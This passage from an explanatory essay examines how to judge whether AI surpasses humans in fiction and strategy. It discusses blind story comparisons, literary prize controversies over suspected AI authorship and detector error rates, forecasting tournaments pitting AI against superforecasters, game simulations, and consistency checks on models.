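Lawrence's test had plenty of voters but very few stories. If ChatGPT and the four authors were equally good, an AI story would still come first half the time. *Bot or not* has a similar weakness. If readers rate stories on a seven-point scale, and the average scores of stories by the same kind of author have a standard deviation of half a point, then with three stories on each side, the gap between the human and AI averages has a standard error of about 0.4 points, even if a million people read each story. An advantage of 6% on a score of 4.5 is smaller than that, at less than 0.3 points. Matching the themes would reduce the error somewhat, but using more stories is more reliable. With 100 on each side, the standard error would fall to 0.07 points.

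Larger samples of stories would show more reliably which side was better on average, but the side with the better average may not have produced the best work. That matters because people remember a literature more for its best stories than for its average ones. Suppose readers' liking for human stories has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a machine's stories average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Down To Earth reported more stylistic diversity among human writers than in AI stories, which gives some reason to expect less variety from a machine. A reader shown one story of each kind would prefer the machine's 68% of the time, close to the rate at which Chakrabarty's general readers preferred the fine-tuned models. Yet the best of 1,000 stories by this machine would score about 1.5, and around 70 of every 1,000 human stories would beat it.

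The length of the passages also matters. Readers of *Middlemarch* also admire what George Eliot does with something mentioned 500 pages earlier, and a machine could write superb paragraphs without being able to do that. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that 450 words are enough to isolate the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain over a whole book. That may be so, but a passage of that length can't test whether a writer can use details from hundreds of pages earlier.

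Blind comparisons against the best human work are hard to run because good judges have already read it. An MFA student would recognize a page of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Readers who would not recognize it are mostly the least practised, like the lay readers in Porter and Machery's test, who could prefer an imitation of Shakespeare to Shakespeare. Practised judges could also vote against a machine that wrote better than Morrison in a way they could not yet appreciate.

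Researchers can avoid the problem of recognition by asking a leading author for new work. The contest between Pron and GPT-4 did this, and the critics preferred Pron's synopses in about 87% of comparisons. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might win. But that would show only that six critics preferred a machine's synopses of imaginary films to those of one novelist, who is admired for other work.

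## What happened when juries chose work suspected of being written by AI?

Some juries have given literary prizes to work whose authors openly used AI. Others have chosen work that readers later suspected AI had written, and in 2025 and 2026 several of those prizes led to cancelled books or investigations. The institutions that ran the prizes mostly argued about who had written the text and said little about whether the jury had been right to admire it.

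### Prizes that allowed AI

The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese short-story prize, accepts entries made partly with AI. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, the organizers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly AI-made, and said three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some stage. The winners gave widely varying accounts of what the AI did.

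| Year | Story and author | Award | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Are You There?*, Kamome Ashizawa | Excellence | A little of the text |
| 2025 | *The Last Painter*, Toh Katagiri | Excellence | Undisclosed; Katagiri reportedly told the other finalists that every sentence was the author's own |
| 2026 | *Genome Tower*, Shamizui | Grand Prix | Apparently only the name of a fictional disease |
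| 2026 | *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, En Shijima | Excellence | Unclear, but Shijima said the work felt more like "choosing" than "writing" |
| 2026 | *Erinnerung*, Rino Takinouchi | Excellence | Initial material, which the author heavily rewrote |

If AI made no difference to an entry's chances, there would be only about a 4% chance that at least three of the four winners came from the 23% of entries that were AI-assisted. This is some evidence that AI helped, but it counts *Genome Tower*, which would hardly have been a worse story if its author had invented the name of the disease instead of getting it from AI. Ashizawa's experience also suggests that AI wasn't an advantage. Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and the winner was one that Ashizawa had mostly written, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

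The Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French prize that opened for entries in October 2026, accepts only fiction written by a language model. Dancey-Downs reports in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that entrants must submit their prompts as proof that a machine did the writing.

The Japanese publisher AlphaPolis reacted very differently to a web novel that won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in its 2025 fantasy awards. The author said generative AI had produced a large majority of the text. AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation and changed its rules, although Yu found no confirmation that it formally revoked the awards.

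### The novel removed from the Goncourt longlist

On September 21, 2026, the French retail chain Fnac gave its annual novel prize to *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. The jury consisted of 800 readers and booksellers (Cordier, 2026, *Le guide du Prix du Roman Fnac*). Within hours, an anonymous X account with 92 followers claimed, after using the AI-text detector Pangram, that AI had written almost the whole book (Puliafito, 2026, *Un successo letterario travolto dalle ia*).

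Orélien denied the claim and linked the attacks to racism he said he had faced in France. His publishers, Boréal in Quebec and Grasset in France, defended him. Journalists then found that he had plagiarized in earlier work, including newspaper articles from 2012 to 2014 that contained passages translated almost word for word from other writers.

On September 25, the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from the longlist for France's best-known literary prize. Its statement cited the plagiarism and several analyses indicating that the novel was "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence" (English text in Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). One academician, Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the decision. *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (RTL, 2026) reported that all eight novels on the second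 list had also been run through Pangram.

Boréal changed its position on October 21. The publisher said new evidence indicated AI use in the writing process, contrary to Orélien's repeated assurances. It said it would not reprint the novel or publish him again (La Télé, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*, 2026). The evidence was in the metadata of working documents. Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, points out that such traces do not yet show exactly what the AI did, and Boréal said it did not know how much AI had been used.

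RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported the next day that Orélien still maintained he had written the book. He has said he used AI for research, and has admitted the earlier plagiarism. Yu's entry on the novel covers Boréal's decision but mentions no withdrawal of the Fnac prize.

### What a detector's score means

A detector looks for patterns of wording learned from texts of known origin and estimates whether a machine produced each part of a new text. When the broadcaster France 24 ran Orélien's whole novel through the detector Pangram, it classified 92% of the text as written or assisted by AI. That figure is a share of the text, not a 92% chance that a machine wrote the novel. "Assisted" can cover anything from correcting a sentence to drafting it.

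Tipismana Urbano (2026) reports in *The Part About the Machines* that, in one of its recent internal tests on English text, Pangram missed 0.37% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.0090% of human ones. She adds that outside researchers have confirmed error rates in this range.

Suppose machines wrote 1,000 of 100,000 prize entries. At those rates, Pangram would flag about 996 of the machine-written entries and nine of the 99,000 human ones, so more than 99% of the flagged entries would be machine-written. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written literary fiction in French or Spanish, it would flag 990 human entries to a prize in those languages, and about half of the accusations based on the score alone would be wrong.

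A novel's length doesn't remove this uncertainty. A detector that mistakes a writer's style for a machine's will probably do so on every page, so a high score for a whole book may reflect one repeated error. Orélien had defended his repetitions as typical of Haitian writing. Lucide, a French company that sells a competing detector, tested this explanation on 17 other books, seven of them by Haitian or African authors. It classified every chapter of Orélien's novel as generated, and none of the other books. This is evidence against his explanation, but seven books are a small sample. Even if Lucide's detector wrongly flagged a third of books by such authors, it would flag none of the seven about 6% of the time.

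The Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the removal in an RTL interview, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that everything converged whichever detectors were used. But the news agency AFP had tried eight more detectors on two passages from the novel and got conflicting results. One rated the passages very probably human, another gave a 100% probability of AI, and two gave one passage a substantial chance of being machine-written and the other no chance.

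These contradictions show only that some detectors are bad. Widely shared screenshots showed the first page of *Frankenstein* classified as AI writing, and Tipismana Urbano traces them to a program called TextGuard. An AFP investigation found that TextGuard misclassified human text and then charged users to "humanize" it. Other critics posted machine-written texts that Pangram had classified as human. These failures to detect AI are little evidence of how often Pangram misclassifies human writing. But both they and Pangram's poor record on fine-tuned models suggest that a careful user can avoid detection.

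### Prizes that stood

In October 2026, Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. She also called the story "bad", according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's experiences.

The organizers opened a review on October 11 and announced a month later that the award stood. According to The Caine Prize's *Press* page, they interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. An independent forensic investigator also analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence of generative AI and concluded that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship.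 From 2027, publishers and shortlisted writers will have to make declarations about AI. allAfrica (2026) reported that Kundizeza had been cleared.

Draft files can't rule out every way of copying in text from elsewhere. But they are evidence of how this author wrote this story, whereas a detector analyzes only the finished text.

The Mexican publisher Almadía released much less of its evidence. Its new €20,000 prize for short novels explicitly barred AI. The Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas won it in July 2026 with *Donde el agua trabaja* ("Where the Water Works"), about a young woman exploited as a grape picker. On October 23, El País reported that Pangram attributed 99% of the novel to AI. Silva Rojas denied it and said he had written and revised the book himself, according to Zócalo's *David Silva Rojas niega usar IA en la novela ganadora* (2026). Almadía suspended his book tour while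 it investigated, but said neither the jury nor its editors had suspected AI when they read the novel, as Grupo de Diarios América's *Polémica por otra novela premiada por un prestigioso jurado* (2026) reported.

On November 6 Almadía upheld the award and asked El País to apologize. It said technologists, lawyers and linguistic experts had taken part in its review, which relied on material Silva Rojas supplied. Its statement gave no proof or details, as La Nación's *El escándalo que mueve la literatura en español* noted, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

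Readers accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that he had not, and then made him the overall winner. The magazine Granta, which had published his story, decided to stop entering partnerships in which it has no editorial control.

### Did anyone change their mind about the writing?

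The Académie Goncourt did not say in its statement whether Orélien's prose was worse than its members had thought when they longlisted the book. AlphaPolis cancelled its edition because of how the author had made the novel, so it did not need to claim that readers had stopped liking it. The Caine Prize and Almadía decided that their authors had not used AI, so they also had no need to revisit the juries' opinions. The Caine Prize calls "The Blue Fighter" a "powerful story" on its *2026 Winner* page, and the published findings of the review concern only the story's authorship.

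Critics were more willing to discuss the writing. According to Cuarto Poder's *Silva Rojas gana premio Almadía*, the Almadía jury had praised the novel's "masterly" use of silence and short sentences that fell like drips of water in the vineyards. Miklos (2026), in *Donde el cuerpo no trabaja*, set out to judge the book before turning to the controversy and found it merely normal, not even terrible. He objected, for example, to the opening sentence, which states that a decision made itself and then adds that this happened almost without thought. Tipismana Urbano, whose family has worked the land in the same region, called it "a pretty bad book" full of mawkish clichés.

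These critics already knew about the allegations, and readers tend to rate a text lower when they believe a machine wrote it. But Miklos's objection to the book's first sentence applies whoever wrote it, and a reader could have made it before the allegations. The novelist Patricio Pron also criticized the literary world, writing that publishers had accustomed readers to books so bad that machines could have written them. In the Orélien case, Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, accuses institutions of shifting the blame onto one author to protect their own authority, and sees racism in how readily people suspected a Black writer of fraud.

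There is a good argument that an author's identity is part of a work's worth. Dancey-Downs thinks prizes are for writers, and the Académie describes its role as honouring literature by men and women. A prize can reward an achievement as well as a text, and a person who passes off a machine's work as their own has not achieved what the jury meant to honour. Some stories are also testimony. Kundizeza was glad to have a story "drawn from my own experiences" recognized, and a reader who values it for that reason would lose something if a machine had invented it, even with the same words.

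The opposing argument is that the text hasn't changed, so if a jury admired a novel's silences, they are still there after the prize is withdrawn. On this view, either the jury was right and a text of doubtful origin is good, or it was wrong and would have been wrong about the same text by a human author. Withdrawing the honour because of the text's origin corrects the record of who earned it, but doesn't overturn the jury's judgment of its quality. An institution could test that judgment by giving the text to a new jury, mixed with other entries and with all authors' names removed. Neither the Caine Prize's account of its review nor the Académie's statement mentions such a test.

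During his 1997 chess match against Deep Blue, Kasparov suspected that a human had helped the computer, because one move seemed too good for a machine. Human help would have changed who deserved credit for the move, but not how strong it was or who won the game. The disputed literary works had no comparable result to show their quality. The only evidence was the opinion of juries, and once people doubted who had written the works, many thought the juries had been fooled.

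### Why a prize does not show superhuman quality

Even if a machine had written every word of a winning novel, the prize would show only that a jury preferred it to the other entries. Almadía received 2,204 manuscripts, but not all of the best living novelists had submitted one. Some prizes are much easier to win. In 2023 a Chinese science-fiction contest gave a second prize to a story that Shen Yang had produced with AI over 66 rounds of prompting. The organizer knew that AI had been used but the judges did not, so this was close to a blind comparison. However, 18 stories shared the second prize, and 90 of roughly 200 entries won something.

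Human help also makes it hard to credit a machine with the win. Takinouchi corrected ChatGPT's confused pronouns and broken logic and replaced the ending before *Erinnerung* won its Hoshi award. Judges are also inconsistent when they choose among good entries, so the winner may not be the best work in the contest.

AI-written work can also win simply because people submit so much of it. If 491 of 2,107 entries were entirely machine-written, and each was half as likely to win as a human entry, machine-written entries would still win about one first prize in eight.

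## How could a better strategist be recognized?

The results of strategic decisions are weak evidence of who chose well. A company that enters a market may be bankrupt some years later, and a government that arms an ally may see that ally win its war. But such big decisions are rare, each result depends partly on luck, and nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to.

### How many decisions would it take?

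Suppose an ordinary adviser's recommendations succeed 50% of the time and a better adviser's succeed 60% of the time. Researchers commonly design a test so that it wrongly singles out an ordinary performer only 5% of the time and detects a better one 80% of the time. The number of decisions this takes is

*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194.

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single result for each adviser, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the multiples for the 5% and the 80%. An adviser who made two major decisions a year would need 97 years. Over 20 decisions, the better adviser would have a worse record than the ordinary one about a fifth of the time.

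The calculation also assumes that the results are independent, but decisions in the same war or market are affected by much of the same luck. Any number of results with a correlation of only 0.1 give no more information than ten independent ones, by the same formula used for averaging the verdicts of generations of critics.

Strategists also attract attention because of their good records. If 1,000 people guess at random on ten questions, each with two equally likely answers, about one will get all ten right. If ten of the 1,000 instead had a 60% success rate, someone with a perfect record would still have about a 94% chance of being a guesser, because each skilled person has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right.

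A long series of quick bets is much better evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A bettor with no advantage has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that (35/2,000,000), so luck is an unlikely explanation unless tens of thousands of people were trying something similar. Bets on Kalshi can settle within days, and the winnings can go into the next bet, while a chief executive may wait five years to learn how one acquisition turned out.

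### The option nobody tried

Even a clear result doesn't show what would have happened under a different strategy. In the early 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would, and liberals thought it probably would not. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says the answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been an item on an ideology scale. He compares such debates to experiments in which the researchers can invent the control group's data.

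Poker researchers can subtract much of the luck from a hand's result because they know the odds of every card. Nobody knows the odds that the Soviet Union would have survived under a different American president, so historians can't make the same correction.

### Judging a decision by its result

People also read too much into single results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions that included the odds. In one, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both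 cases and the instructions asked the students to judge the thinking behind the decision. Over seven such pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found larger effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Each person in the new study saw only one version of a case, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer for consistency. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher.

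Judging a decision partly by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. The students knew the odds, so the patient's death gave them no new information about the decision. But someone who doesn't know what the physician knew can reasonably take a death as a sign that the risk was higher than it seemed. Outcomes are also informative when people disagree about a strategy's odds. If a strategist gave a plan a 92% chance of success and a critic gave it 50%, a failure is about six times as likely on the critic's estimate (50% against 8%), so it should shift opinion toward the critic. This comparison is only possible if both wrote down their probabilities beforehand.

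### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments make people write down their probabilities. Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and waited to see which came true. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) repeats the comparison that the experts were barely more accurate than dart-throwing chimps. In later tournaments, Tetlock identified a small group of much better forecasters, whom he called superforecasters.

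A tournament replaces a broad question, such as whether China will become unstable, with many narrow ones that will have definite answers by a set date, such as whether food riots will break out in a particular city. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% earns 0.25.

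Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they really believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say so, but 0.30 if they claim to be certain, and lower is better. Advisers therefore can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating their confidence, though doing so might help them in a meeting.

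ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. It is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, and scores accuracy as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead. A year later, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

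The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute must adjust statistically for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair.

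The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's score against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | AI team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
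| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result was a near-tie (*p* = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. Forecasters can nearly tie even if their skill differs modestly. If all the events had even odds, it would take about 785 questions to show that a forecaster who gave the exact probabilities was better than one who was always ten percentage points off, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before. The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus.

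AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. If they become clearly better, the same tournaments will show it, and a judge won't need to understand any of their arguments.

### Does forecasting skill carry over to strategy?

One argument that skill at forecasting carries over to strategy is that choosing between two policies means estimating what would follow from each, so someone who estimates well should choose well. Tetlock considered forecasters who had predicted, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both what would happen if the United States invaded and what would happen if it did not. Some would have foreseen the sectarian conflict that followed the invasion. Tetlock thought it was not meaningless to infer that their predictions about Iraq without an invasion deserved more trust too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that this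 depends on how similar the questions are. Accuracy about Iraqi politics after an invasion should carry over to Iraqi politics without one, but accuracy about what Washington would do might not.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found them significantly less accurate on conditional questions (those with an "if" in them), apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea. Experts Alexander spoke to in late 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

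A strategist needs to know what a choice would cause, and even an accurate conditional forecast may not show that. Alexander's example is whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer could be yes just because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues, which wouldn't tell a voter what a Democratic victory would cause. An AI system could try to isolate the victory's effect by forecasting every combination of the other relevant conditions, which for ten yes-or-no conditions means 1,024 cases. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

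Some of the accuracy may also come from prediction market prices, which a general planning a campaign does not have. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had been given and found that none demonstrably beat those prices after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast did not beat them either.

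Forecasts also become less accurate over longer periods. Tetlock's superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead, but in his earlier tournaments hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance at five years. Skill varies by subject too. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. It did, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. He describes the miss as part of a run of forecasts that underestimated AI progress, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

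The most serious gap, I'd argue on the evidence of Go, concerns options that nobody has thought of.

 

Tournament forecasters answer questions that someone else has written, and before AlphaGo played move 37, nobody would have written a question about it. A strategist who found moves like that might be no better than others at the standard questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also points out that decision makers can't work out what to do from the probability of one outcome alone. They need to know why it is likely and what would change it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that combining AI forecasts with other sources improves accuracy, but it makes no claim about the quality of decisions.

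### Worlds that can run twice

In a simulation, unlike in real history, researchers can go back and try the other option. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, used this in a program called FOCUS, in which hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, did the same with AI forecasters. One of their simulations was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. They had computer players play eight games to turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times with different random events. If a city fell in 700 of the 1,000 continuations, its true probability of falling was 70%, and a forecast of 60% received a penalty of (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The score didn't depend on what happened in any single game, which removed the luck that makes real results hard to interpret.

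On questions whose true probability lay between 5% and 95%, even the best of the 24 language models had an average error of 0.103, compared with 0.074 for a forecast that used the average frequency from the other games. When the researchers told the models something that happened later in a game, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and the forecasts did not become more accurate on average. These scores probably understate what AI can do, because the models saw only a written report of each game and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

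The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where they predicted how many people would catch a disease if some of the population were vaccinated. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. A health minister faces a similar question but can't observe the same epidemic both with and without the vaccine, as a simulation allows.

Some evidence suggests that skill in these worlds carries over to forecasting the real one. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.90) but only loosely matched their ranking on ForecastBench (0.37). Once Lee and colleagues allowed for the models' general ability, they could no longer be confident of any link. The models also tended to forecast too low in both settings. In FreeCiv, they gave results 150 turns ahead a 25% chance of exceeding a given level, but the results exceeded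 it about 56% of the time. This happened even more often with historical measles cases in the United States.

### Winning at Diplomacy and at war games

Forecasting a game is still different from playing it. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises. Meta's program CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. According to Meta's paper in Science, *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy*, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

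That is a strong result, though well short of beating the best players, and it does not show which skill produced the wins. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games between people and CICERO. The program consistently outplayed its opponents but had difficulty with persuasion and deception, and the researchers concluded that it won mainly through its choice of moves. Its wins are therefore not good evidence of skill at negotiation.

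The board game Diplomacy also leaves out much of what makes foreign policy hard. Every player knows the map, the legal moves and how many armies each side has, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A real government may not know how many missiles its rival has, or whether its own voters would call the result a victory.

Military war games include more of these complications, but people have to decide what the rules allow. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy forces and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organizers brought the ships back so that the exercise could continue, and later restricted what he could do. If the simulation was realistic, he had exposed a serious weakness in American plans, but people could not tell from the score whether it was. The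 simulation may have exaggerated what small boats can do, in which case he had found a weakness in the simulation, much as the programs that beat KataGo found a weakness in their opponent.

A machine that plays millions of simulated wars has many chances to find flaws in the simulator. One precaution is to test it in several simulators, built by different teams on different assumptions. If it wins in all of them, it is less likely to be exploiting an error in one, though the teams may still share a mistaken belief about how real adversaries behave.

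### Rating business plans

The remaining substitute is to ask experts to judge a plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared language models with entrepreneurs and investors, using material from a startup accelerator and a startup competition. They concluded that the models could already generate and evaluate strategies about as well as the people.

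For generating plans, this means that evaluators liked the machine's work about as much as the entrepreneurs'. But investors may mark down a better plan because it rejects an assumption they share, and a model trained on extensive business writing is likely to have learned what they expect to read. Using a model as the judge does not solve these problems. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (Doshi et al., 2025) found that individual AI evaluations of business models were often inconsistent and biased. Averaging over several models and prompts brought the rankings closer to those of human experts. This is useful for approximating an expert panel at lower cost, but agreement with experts can't show that a plan is better than they realize.

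One advantage of ratings is that experts can reject an obviously flawed plan before anyone spends money on it. They are probably less reliable at choosing among good plans, as juries and wine judges were.

Strategic advice is easier to test in business than in war or diplomacy because there are thousands of similar firms. Researchers can give advice to some of them at random, and the rest show roughly what would have happened without it. Otis and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, did this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some could consult an AI mentor built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. After five months, the mentor had made no difference to revenue and profit on average, but businesses that had been doing well did better with it and those that had been struggling did worse.

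A newer model than GPT-4 might do better, but the method would work for any adviser, including one whose reasoning nobody could follow. Researchers would need about 390 firms in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that succeed. They could find that many bakeries or repair shops, and perhaps that many software startups, but a government deciding how to deal with a nuclear rival has only its own case.

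## What can be checked without a judge as good as the performer?

A government can check whether its adviser's answers contradict one another even if it will never learn how the option it rejected would have turned out. If the adviser says a rival has a 30% chance of attacking this year and a 20% chance of attacking within two years, at least one figure is wrong, and the government can see this without knowing anything about the rival. Several methods similarly replace the question of whether an answer is right with a narrower one that a weaker judge can settle.

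### Answers that contradict each other

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general test. The tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. If the system's answers aren't related that way, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

Chess has many such relations. If White and Black swap positions and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move has exactly the same prospects as before. A forced move is the only legal one, so playing it can't change who is winning. Rotating the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and nobody can castle. An engine's evaluation should stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best. Fluri and colleagues tested all four relations on Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions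 from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Check | Positions | Values differ by more than 0.05 | Values differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Engine's own best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one, from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black that allowed White to force mate. Its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling.

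For forecasts, the relations come from probability theory. The chances that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%. GPT-4, now long superseded, missed that total by more than 20 percentage points on 11% of questions. Rewording a question moved its forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. It also broke Bayes' rule, which says that P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), in 59% of cases. That figure looks worse than it is because the researchers took the square root of the gap before applying their threshold of 0.2, so a gap of 0.04 was enough to count as a violation.

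Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the money a bettor could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and will trade at those prices. A bettor can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. For an event with forecast *a* and its opposite with forecast *b*, the guaranteed profit in their simulated market is

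*V* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)),

which is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. They counted a failure when *V* reached 0.01, roughly what forecasts of 50% and 60% produce. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed on 58% of such pairs drawn from forecasting websites.

Newer models do better on the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two of them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder check. For example, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates, in separate conversations, the chance that a report is true, the chance that the source is careful, the chance that the report is true if the source is careful, and the chance that it is true if the source is careless. The last three estimates imply a value for the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the implied and direct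 answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from contradictions that persist across wordings. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro all had substantial persistent contradictions.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting systems that research each question separately still often contradict themselves, even in simple ways such as giving a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

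### Consistent and wrong

A contradiction is good evidence of error. In every model Potash tested, direct answers that clashed badly with the model's other answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those that fitted them. Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times as far from the truth as from one another, although some of that error was unavoidable because some questions gave probabilities only in words such as "usually".

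Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks. A biased forecaster can pass all of them. Suppose the true chance of a war is 30% but an adviser puts it at 5%. The adviser correctly believes that oil prices have an 80% chance of doubling if there is a war and a 20% chance otherwise, and so puts the overall chance at 23% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). The right figure is 38%. The adviser's numbers are consistent with one another, so more questions about wars and oil won't expose the mistake. Similarly, a chess engine that overvalues knights equally for both players will still give a position and its mirror image the same value.

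Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, either. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the model did better on the checks they had used, but not reliably on other checks or on real outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports gains in both consistency and accuracy when a model instead reviews the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts. This is plausible, since the model can't tell from the numbers alone which forecast rests on a mistake, but may be able to tell from the reasoning.

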